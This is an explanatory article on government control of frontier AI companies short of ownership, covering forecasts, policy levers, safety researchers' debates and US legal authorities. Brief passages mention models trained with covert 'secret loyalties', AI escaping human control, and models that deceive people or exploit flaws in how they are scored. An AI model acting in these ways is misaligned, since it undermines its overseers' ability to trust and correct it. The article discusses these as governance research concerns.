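# Soft Nationalization: Government Control of Frontier AI Companies Short of Ownership

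## What soft nationalization means and where the idea came from

Soft nationalization is the gradual growth of government control over companies that remain privately owned, through policy instruments such as reporting rules, inspections, licenses, contracts and vetoes. In writing about artificial intelligence, the term dates from August 2024. It mostly concerns a handful of American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Under total nationalization, the state takes over ownership as well as control. A government project is a single state-run or state-directed effort to build advanced AI. People who use that phrase usually have in mind the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb.

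Governments are interested in frontier AI because a model that can find and exploit software flaws, or help someone design a pathogen, is useful to their militaries and dangerous if an enemy has it.

### How a model gets from training to the public

A frontier model starts as a huge set of random numbers. Its developers train it on text, code and images for weeks or months, using many thousands of specialized chips. The model predicts the next piece of the material, and software measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. Further training on tasks that people or other programs grade turns this text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that can operate a computer by itself. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model with enough hardware.

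The company normally starts with internal deployment, using the model in its own operations to write code, for example, or to help with research on the next model. It can then release the model by selling access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own or a partner's servers, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

Each stage gives a government a different point of control. A frontier training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that a company can hardly hide one, so it is a natural place to require a permit. Weights are a file, and the concern is that someone will steal them. Internal deployment leaves almost no trace outside the company, so officials learn of it only if someone inside has a duty to tell them. A company that hosts its model can cut off users within hours, but nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded, so an order to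 withdraw a model works only against companies that kept the weights to themselves.

### Ownership and control

Owning a company means having a claim on its profits and, usually, a vote on who runs it. Control, in the sense that matters here, is the power to make particular decisions about a model:

- who may train it
- who may see it, including its test results and the research behind it
- who may hold the weights
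- who may use it, and for what
- who decides on its release
- who can have it withdrawn

By default, the company makes all of these choices, within the general law. A government can take over one of them and leave the rest to the company. The 2026 Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats custody, access and release authority as the real stakes, and places formal seizure only at the far end of a long continuum.

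A state can also own part of a company without controlling it. If it held non-voting shares in an AI company, it would collect dividends but have no say over what the company released. With a "golden share", a special share that carries a veto over major decisions, it could block a merger or a sale while owning almost nothing. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, therefore asks separately which kinds of public stakes in AI companies spread the economic gains and which strengthen oversight.

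### Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project

The term "soft nationalization" entered the AI debate as a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who released a book-length manuscript, "Situational Awareness", on June 4, 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024), and he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. AGI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.

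In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

He based the timing partly on Covid. In late February 2020 officials were still dismissing the danger, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expected AI to follow the same course. After a few more leaps in ability, something would alarm the government, perhaps a model hacking critical systems unaided or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs, and its response would be late and clumsy. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project began that way too. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico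 Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and the full-scale effort started only in December 1941.

Aschenbrenner thought regulating private AI companies would not be enough. He believed no private company could protect its model weights against the full force of Chinese espionage, and that this alone nearly settled the matter. He also thought it absurd to leave the most powerful military technology in the world under the command of a chief executive. Regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but he foresaw a year in which the situation would change every week.

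He described his main claim as a forecast and not a recommendation, but the chapter is both, since he also argues at length that the project is the only sane option. He did not insist on literal nationalization. The arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or it might be a joint venture between cloud providers, AI labs and the government.

The idea spread quickly. By the time *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

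### The reply from Convergence Analysis

In August 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, answered that a single consolidated project was a narrow and unlikely possibility. They expected the US government to adopt one policy measure after another as national security seemed to require, until it was hard to tell regulation from nationalization. It would turn to total nationalization only as a last resort.

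Cheng and Katzke started from premises that Aschenbrenner shared. Private American companies lead the field, advanced AI will shift the balance of power, and Washington has for decades treated military and technological superiority as a top priority. They concluded that the government would want control, but gave three reasons why it would stop short of ownership.

The officials who would have to order a takeover mostly believe that private competition produced the American lead, and they would fear losing that lead. A takeover would also be very hard to carry out. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars in 2024 and had built their long-term plans around their AI labs. Many versions of total nationalization would also have to include Nvidia, which had about 80 percent of the market for AI chips and was worth some $3 trillion. The government might not need ownership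 anyway, because it can demand what it wants, such as secure model weights, early access and no sales to adversaries, without buying the companies.

That last reason seems the strongest. The others are drawbacks that matter less as alarm grows. An early commenter objected that a government truly frightened of superintelligence would find a way past the legal and financial trouble. Convergence Analysis replied that even then it was unclear what ownership would add to control. It also said that policymakers might take three to five years to become as worried as AI safety researchers already were, and that it expected the government to use some of the levers in the meantime.

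The two forecasts are more similar than their terms suggest, because Aschenbrenner's joint venture could also leave every shareholder in place. They disagree about whether the companies would remain competitors. Aschenbrenner expected a single merged effort after a sudden shift in Washington, while Cheng and Katzke expected several companies to keep competing as the government gradually increased its control over them.

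### The thirteen groups of levers

Cheng and Katzke sorted the government's options for controlling AI companies into thirteen groups and ordered the options within each group roughly from mild to severe. The table shows the first and last option in each group.

| Group | Mild end | Severe end |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Monitoring data on key metrics and incidents | Permanent government liaisons inside the company |
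| Government management | Official advisers to the leadership | Government approval or appointment of executives |
| Government projects | One-off contracts | Key teams merged into a federal agency |
| Development limits | Reports on large training runs | A ban on research above a threshold |
| Customer limits | Disclosure of major customers | A state agency as sole distributor |
| Deployment and use limits | Reports on uses and misuse | A state agency that decides on all uses |
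| Computing limits | Reports on chips and clusters | State ownership of major clusters |
| Personnel | Security clearances | State employment of key researchers |
| Research and information | Classification of some research | State ownership of intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity | Incident reporting | Government audits with simulated attacks |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | A federal off switch |
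| Shareholding | A minority stake of perhaps 10 to 25 percent | A full buyout |
| Profits and tax | Limits on shifting profits abroad | Caps on investors' returns |

The group on development limits, for example, runs from reporting requirements to a ban. Under the mildest option, a company must tell the government about a frontier-scale training run or a breakthrough in capability, but can then proceed as it likes. The next step is pre-approval, where the company may not start a run above a certain size until an official agrees. A licensing system goes further by requiring the company to get, and regularly renew, permission to work on advanced systems at all. Cheng and Katzke compared this with the way the Food and Drug Administration handles new medicines. The strictest option is a ban, for which their precedent was the US moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The important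 change is from reporting to pre-approval, because the government then decides whether a run can go ahead instead of only being told about it.

Cheng and Katzke were predicting all this, and said they did not advocate any of the levers or a national security approach to AI in general. They wanted safety researchers to plan for what was likely to happen. Some safety researchers have since made the separate argument that partial control is preferable to a government project. Cheng and Katzke illustrated their forecast with three invented scenarios. In one, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away top researchers with enormous salaries and the US government restricts travel. In another, a Chinese advance in autonomous drone swarms in 2029 leads to security clearances and government seats on company boards. The third, set in 2035, is the only one in which the state buys a company outright,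 a biotech startup whose AI can design targeted viruses.

This list is so long that almost any outcome between leaving the AI companies alone and buying them would fit the forecast, which makes it hard to prove wrong. Banks and nuclear plants are licensed and inspected, yet hardly anyone would say that the state has nationalized them, even softly. The term is more useful when one asks which decision has moved from the company to the government, and how firmly. By that test, The Cairo Review judged in 2026 that soft nationalization was "already underway" and that the fight had shifted to who decides when a model is safe enough to release.

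### The American agencies

No single department is in charge of frontier AI in the United States. The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within its standards institute, NIST. The center was called the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change in June 2025, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That title is the center's newest name, which follows a September 29, 2026 directive requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The News International reported in *Trump's super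 intelligence rebrand* (2026). The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The Pentagon is the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. It buys frontier models, and it contains the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and defends the government's most sensitive ones. The NSA has an unusually strong position because its director determines which models count as covered frontier models, those that cross a classified threshold for ability in cyberattack. The director has this power under an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A senior NSA official has also asked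 for the agency to have access to all AI models, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of hospitals, utilities and other critical infrastructure. On paper it shares the work on frontier models with the NSA and the Treasury, while Commerce has only a consulting role. Its position looks weaker in practice, since *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found no sign of CISA in the government's latest AI security project.

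### From the Biden order to late 2026

President Biden signed a broad order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements for CAISI to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Trump's June 2 order set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days and ruled out using it to create mandatory licensing. But the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that by early July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The White House finalized its review framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Company leaders signed a voluntary safety pact on September 29. In October, the director of national intelligence,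 Jay Clayton, took over the White House's AI portfolio, as DiMolfetta reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). By November, CAISI's staff were answering informally to the White House, ABC News reported.

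## Why some safety researchers prefer partial control to a government project

Cheng and Katzke forecast partial control but do not recommend it. Other researchers think it would be safer than the alternatives. Their argument is roughly that AI companies competing with each other will spend too little on safety, so governments should not leave them alone. A single state project would end that competition, but it would concentrate too much power and remove the rivals who could expose its mistakes. With partial control, the government could protect the companies' models from theft and stop a dangerous training run, while several developers stay in business.

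The fullest examination of this argument is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They compared how one project and several would affect races, security against theft and the concentration of power. They thought it very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad, but guessed that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. They also thought that how well either arrangement was run mattered more than the number of projects.

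### Competition between companies

A disaster would ruin a company's reputation and invite regulation, so every developer has some reason to be careful. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, an essay the Institute for Law & AI announced in April 2026, consider those reasons too weak because the worst harms, such as those to national security or democratic stability, would fall mostly on people outside the company. A company that holds a model back for another month of testing bears the whole loss from the delay but gets a small share of the benefit. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that developers' finite cash reserves push them to release products quickly.

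Competition can also improve safety. Forethought points out that rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. That last condition is hard to meet, because customers can notice when a chatbot gives bad advice but not when a company guards its weights poorly or a model has a hidden dangerous ability. Forethought does not claim to know whether competition helps safety more than it harms it.

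There is a good case for restraining the companies, but it does not settle who should do it or how. Merging them into a single project would also restrain them, though perhaps less than expected, because teams inside one project can race each other too.

### One project and the loss of rivals

A merged project would have more chips, money and staff than any of the companies it replaced. With no competitors, it could keep its best systems to itself and give everyone else weaker ones later. It would also have closer ties to the government. Forethought notes that there is only one president, so if there were fewer projects, each would have more contact with the White House, and the two would be less independent of each other.

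Hadshar and Davidson worry most about a coup. A small group with exclusive access to the most capable AI could use it to seize power and keep it permanently. The group might also train the models to have "secret loyalties", so that they covertly serve a particular person. Engineers at rival labs are best placed to discover this because they have the expertise and a motive to expose it, but a single project would leave few such people outside it.

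The designers of a state project could try to make up for this. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and barring the project from political lobbying or investing in media companies. But the government could drop these rules whenever it chose, whereas a company with rivals has to sell its products to survive. The two researchers had seen no plan that looked nearly robust enough, and asked what, concretely, would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

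The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, replies that having several developers may not spread power very widely either. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect massive economic inequality on the current path despite its many developers, and note that anyone who wanted to seize power could still use extortion and similar tools. They call the net effect unclear, but allow that having several developers may make a power grab less likely. Belfield argues that power is already heavily concentrated, since only four or five giant companies and their partners could operate at the frontier in 2024.

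Having four companies instead of a single project still leaves people outside each one who can recognize wrongdoing. But partial control can weaken this advantage. If the same officials approve every company's training runs and releases, they have some of the power that Forethought fears in a single project, even though the companies have separate owners. The companies may also become reluctant to expose wrongdoing by an agency whose approval they need.

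### Theft and the power to stop

Centralizing AI development could improve security, because there would be fewer systems to defend and the government could protect them with its best methods. Forethought accepts this but argues that a single national project would be a more tempting target and might provoke attacks earlier, before its defenses were ready. Some weak points also increase with the number of employees and buildings, so a large enough project could be harder to defend than several small ones. The government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them, without centralizing.

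Belfield expects no AI company to protect itself against determined states unless the government requires and helps all of them to. He uses a five-level scale from the research organization RAND that rates how capable an attacker a company can resist. In 2024, he wrote that no AI company met level 3, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against determined states needs level 4 or 5, where staff might have to report their finances and foreign relatives, work in windowless rooms and leave their phones outside. A company that did this alone would lose employees and fall behind. A common requirement would remove that disadvantage without anyone having to buy the companies, which is probably the best argument for partial control.

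There is less evidence that oversight can stop a dangerous training run. Forethought proposes requiring developers to get a central body's approval before they train a significantly more capable model. Belfield expects simple reporting duties to lead to required risk assessments and then to such a rule, with chips withheld from any company that refused to comply. Hadshar and Davidson think it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing, but they list the failure of regulation among the main ways they could be wrong, since good rules are hard to write for such a young field.

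Foreign competition limits how much the US can slow AI development, whoever owns the labs. A larger lead over China would let the US pause for longer, so it could in principle speed up early in order to slow down later. Pooling all Western chips in one project might lengthen the lead. Forethought doubts that it would, because China could merge its own efforts, try harder to steal the model weights or even blockade Taiwan, and a large bureaucracy could slow the American project. Politicians who had presented the project to the public as a race against China would also find it hard to stop it when a pause was most needed.

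### Recommending and predicting

Among writers who favor partial control, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has the most definite proposal. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he would let one or more corporations develop AGI within a framework set by a government, or in partnership with one. Investors from many countries could buy in, and the arrangement would reduce the risk that a state expropriates their shares. A major step would need the agreement of both the company and its host government, whereas in a Manhattan-style project the government alone decides.

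Winter and Bullock recommend a milder approach, in which governments avoid overregulation now but build the institutions, legal powers and expertise they would need to act later. Their recommendations include reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, the capacity to test models before release, definitions that regulators can update quickly and voluntary standards for securing weights. Bullock (2026) presents this as an alternative both to self-regulation and to heavy restrictions that last until developers prove their systems safe. The US government has already gone further in some respects by making Anthropic suspend access to a model in 2026.

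Forethought belongs only partly in this group. Its researchers lean against a single project, but they mainly want work that would help with or without one, such as research on security and on detecting secret loyalties. They can also imagine an acceptable central project, which would do only the initial training and safety tests and then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a later work-in-progress note, even drafts a treaty for its author's preferred version of an international effort.

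Barnett and Scher, like Cheng and Katzke, are making a prediction rather than a recommendation. They expect the government to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, but they consider most forms of that involvement very dangerous.

### The case for a single project

Supporters of a single government project argue first that it would reduce the number of developers who could make an irreversible mistake. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a very powerful model. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. A single project with the same 5 percent risk would be much safer, and if its leaders became alarmed, they could stop work without having to persuade competitors to stop too.

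The numbers are invented, and the result depends on one project being as careful as each of the four. If the project raced harder against China, its risk could rise. Having several developers may also lower the risk from each, because a careful lab that finds a reliable safety method can share it with the others. Still, the arithmetic shows why someone who thinks one failure could be fatal would want fewer developers.

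*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how such a project could slow down, without taking a position on whether it should exist. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements such as more efficient algorithms) grew by a set amount. At each checkpoint, the developers would have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue. Either staff or leaders could call an emergency pause, and a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress could refuse to approve a new training run.

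She uses CRITIC, an American system for rushing critical intelligence to the president, as a model for urgent warnings. In its first year, around 1960, it cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

A regulator could demand most of this from private companies too. The idea of testing at set increases in compute comes from the companies' own safety frameworks. In 2025, OpenAI's framework called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. But a regulator would find it harder to copy a single chain of command, in which one decision stops everyone.

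### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield wants to keep that single decision but avoid a purely American project. He proposes a US-led public-private partnership of allied democracies and the leading Western companies. His model is the F-35 fighter program, in which a main contractor and many subcontractors build the aircraft and allied governments share the cost. He admits that the program is notorious for running late and over budget.

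The members would first order the next generation of AI chips in advance, since the current one would already be sold. They would then build a cluster of these chips in the US and train one frontier model on it as a pilot. If the pilot succeeded, they would invest in a larger cluster every one to two years. Next, the partnership would absorb private frontier training. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, though Belfield would not ban companies from doing their own training. Companies could join, build on the partnership's models or train smaller ones with older chips. In the last phase, rivals such as China could use the partnership to verify that nobody was running a secret project.

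Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project ranked first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding an adversarial race, second on security and last on feasibility. The purely national project ranked first on security but last on peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race. The private project ranked last on legitimacy, security and safety.

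These are his own judgments, and he does not expect them to settle the debate. He leaves out the option that Forethought has in mind, several private companies under strong regulation, although he designs such regulation earlier in the same paper. He also concedes that the partnership would concentrate power further, from perhaps four projects to perhaps one. Allies would be a weaker check than the word "partnership" implies, because he expects the US to make the decisions and only notify or consult the others. Their leverage would come from the threat to withdraw, which is serious coming from the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies are essential to making advanced chips.

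Rising costs are a large part of the argument. Belfield expected frontier clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, so much that a company would be staking its existence on one. So far, the companies have raised the money themselves.

### Thierer and Ackerman

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejected both hard and soft nationalization in June 2026. He uses "soft" mainly for government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals, but his objections extend to licensing and mandatory reviews. He argues that innovation comes from many firms trying things nobody planned, and that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. He predicts that once officials decide which firms and uses to approve, companies will put their effort into pleasing them, and favored companies will use the rules to keep newcomers out.

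For historical evidence, Thierer relies mainly on Alfred Kahn, an economist President Carter chose to lead the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and prices. Kahn found the agency so committed to the existing airlines that he thought abolishing it was the only effective remedy. Thierer also cites a recent case in which the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He argues that officials with similar influence over AI companies could pressure them over what their models tell people.

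The airline comparison fits some instruments better than others. A license to train frontier models would resemble a license to fly a route, because its holder would gain whenever the government refused a competitor. A test for dangerous cyber abilities that doesn't control prices or entry gives an established company much less to exploit. Thierer would rely on broad taxes and generally applicable regulations, but it is hard to see how either would protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service. He is close to Forethought on power, though, because both regard a variety of independent models as a safeguard.

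The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants full government ownership of the AI companies. In his column *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 30, 2026), he attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. He also quotes an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Ackerman considers it nihilistic to keep building AI while believing that.

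Some readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout, so a few days later he published a longer version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), in which he insists that the owners should get nothing. He sees the issue as whether the public or a few very rich men are sovereign, and he would use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry in the name of national defense.

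Seizure without payment would meet fierce legal and political resistance, as Belfield had observed of any expropriation. Ackerman's position also contains a tension, because he objects that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state, yet a takeover through presidential defense powers could complete that merger. The 2026 essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* makes a more conditional case, that the government should step in if investors lose faith in the two companies.

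### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher find both private development and a national project unacceptable. They describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then halt that work until they have good reason to think it can resume safely, which could take decades. In the "US National Project", the US government races to build superhuman AI and tries to gain control over AI development worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the situation in early 2025, with companies in charge and little government interference. Under "Threat of Sabotage", progress stays slow because the great powers sabotage each other's projects or threaten to. The table gives their ratings of the risks.

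| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Loss of control means that AI systems disempower humanity, and bad lock-in means that harmful conditions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent. A national project does better than Light-Touch only at preventing misuse, because it would keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists. To succeed, it would also have to avoid seven kinds of failure, including losing its lead over China and a power grab by its own leaders. The researchers still consider Light-Touch "untenable" because they think governments will intervene once AI affects the balance of power.

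Barnett and Scher do not rate partial control separately. They place required security measures and inspections under Light-Touch, and mention softer versions of government involvement in their discussion of the national project. Their ratings are therefore little help in judging a system in which several companies remain but need permission for large training runs. Such a system would provide part of the off switch they want, and they note that a short domestic pause could achieve a lot while most frontier development is in the US. Their low ratings for a halt are for one that works, and they state that they assume it is politically and technically feasible.

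### The facts in dispute

One dispute concerns competition with China. Forethought expects a merged American project would make China speed up, but concedes that this argument is weaker if China lacks the chips to compete. Belfield thinks the allies' control of the chip supply would give their partnership a clear lead, and so more time for safety. Barnett and Scher think it hardly matters which country wins, because they expect the winning system would escape human control in either case.

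Another factual question is whether more than one company can afford the largest training runs. If only one can, the market will centralize AI whatever governments prefer. Hadshar and Davidson answer that when revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the revenue and both still cover their costs. Aschenbrenner doubts that private companies can protect their model weights. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several companies, but say that they are not experts.

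The deepest disagreement is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue its developers' intended aims. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, so they see a human coup as comparatively important. They acknowledge that a high enough risk from misaligned AI could outweigh their worry about concentrated power. Barnett and Scher treat loss of control as the default outcome, so they care more about stopping all the developers than about how many there are. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests watching whether models continue to deceive people, exploit flaws in how developers score them, and yield to users who try to bypass their safeguards. If they do, alignment is probably hard. If remedies for these faults keep working as models get larger, it may be easier than MIRI fears.

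## What existing US law lets the government do to AI companies

No US statute gives officials a general power to license an AI model, delay it or take it off the market. They have to rely on laws that Congress wrote to govern arms production, exports, dealings with foreign enemies, inventions and nuclear research. The broadest survey of these laws is *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI. It examines whether the government could use them to track and license AI chips, the training of frontier models and the distribution of those models. It concludes that the government could not, though several of the laws would allow part of this.

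The table lists the main powers, who may use them and what those officials must decide first.

| Power | Who may use it | What they must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: priority orders and allocation | The president, who has delegated the power to six agencies | The order is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense |
| Defense Production Act: information demands | The president, who has delegated the power to the Commerce Department | The information is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act |
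| Defense Production Act: voluntary agreements | The president or delegated officials, with the attorney general | Conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense |
| Export Control Reform Act | The Commerce Department, with other departments | For emerging technologies, that they are essential to national security |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president | An unusual and extraordinary threat, wholly or largely from abroad, amounts to a national emergency |
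| Invention Secrecy Act | The patent commissioner, at a defense agency's request | Disclosing the invention would harm national security |
| Atomic Energy Act | The Department of Energy | Nothing: the data are secret until the department declassifies them |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure that factories filled military orders. Congress has since widened the law's definition of "national defense". The current definition, quoted by the Mercatus Center, includes homeland security, energy production and critical infrastructure. A president could easily argue that this definition covers an AI model that finds software flaws in power plants.

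Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, an official can give a government contract a DO or DX rating. The company must accept the contract and perform it before any unrated work, and DX contracts take priority over DO contracts. During the pandemic, federal agencies used these ratings to get masks and ventilators on the government's timetable. An AI company with a rated contract might have to run the Pentagon's work before its other customers', and the act would protect it if those customers sued over the delay. But Commerce Department regulations let a company refuse a rated contract for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A new model that only the company's staff use seems to fit that description.

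Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities". A memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI describes two ways to turn Title I into a partial licensing system. Officials could reserve scarce chips for companies that met the Commerce Department's conditions, or order companies that didn't meet them to prioritize other work over dangerous frontier models. The memorandum describes this use of Title I as unlikely and unprecedentedly aggressive. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and even during the pandemic the government used Title I to increase production, never to prevent it.

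The statute also requires a finding of scarcity for orders that control how a material is distributed in the civilian market. As Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its defense needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. Rationing chips across the industry would need this finding, but a single rated contract probably would not. A pending bill, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would also limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

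Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A company worth a trillion dollars could easily pay the fine, but its executives might worry about prison.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets officials bring competitors together to agree on a voluntary plan that helps the national defense. A company that follows the plan has a defense against antitrust suits, but the plan cannot bind a company that declines to join. AI companies could use such an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities or set a pace for larger training runs. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it could work as a voluntary substitute for licensing. Trump invoked section 708 in June 2026 to speed up munitions deliveries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026).

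The DPA does not let the government take over companies and run them. Many people believe it does, and *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, tries to correct that misunderstanding. The original act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Ackerman's plan to confiscate the AI companies under the DPA would therefore need a new law. The Selective Service Act of 1948 comes closer to what he wants. If a company refuses a priority order for the armed forces under that act, the president may take possession of its plant and operate it, but must pay fair compensation. The provision covers "articles or materials", and no court has decided whether access to an AI model would count.

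Most of the DPA is temporary. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since extended it for a few months at a time. The latest stopgap law keeps it in force until December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Another stopgap is likely, but it would extend the DPA only if lawmakers included it again. A member of the Senate Appropriations Committee expected the next stopgap to run until February or March, as Trapnell reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). A lapse would suspend the priority, allocation and information powers. It would not affect voluntary agreements under section 708, which Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists among the few provisions that never expire.

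### The 2023 reporting requirement

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets officials collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department has mostly used this power to survey defense-related industries, and before 2023 it had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

President Biden's order of October 2023 used this survey power to impose a continuing reporting duty on AI developers. A company training a large general-purpose model, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run and its security measures. It also had to report who held the model weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight*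 (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to report.

The department had begun demanding this information by late January 2024 but did not publish the details. In September 2024 it proposed a formal rule requiring companies to report each quarter any large training run or computing cluster they planned for the next six months. The department would then send each company a list of questions to answer within 30 days. It had not finalized the rule when Trump rescinded Biden's order, ending the instruction to collect the reports.

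No court ruled on whether the requirement was lawful. Critics had argued that the DPA is about production rather than restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. A writer for the Institute for Law & AI found these arguments "legally dubious", but thought it unusual to demand reports indefinitely, since earlier surveys had recorded an industry's condition at one moment. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that even peacetime surveys intruded on American business owners and workers.

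The argument about production would be stronger against an order to stop a training run than against a request for test results, because a company that hands over test results can still build whatever it likes. As long as the Defense Production Act (DPA) is in force, a future president could require the reports again without asking Congress.

### Export controls inside the United States

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technical knowledge. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a license for some or all destinations. Other controls depend on the customer or the use. The "catch-all" rules, which CSET dates to the early 1990s, apply even to widely available items if, for example, the exporter knows they will help someone make missiles or chemical weapons.

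An export can also take place without anything crossing a border. If an American engineer shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". The rule applies to people on work and student visas but generally exempts permanent residents and refugees. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so export law can affect who works on a model.

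BIS can also inform a single company by letter that a particular transaction needs a license. These "is informed" letters require no public rulemaking. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that BIS is using them more often and has sent them to Nvidia about sales to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic in June 2026, requiring the company to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to two models.

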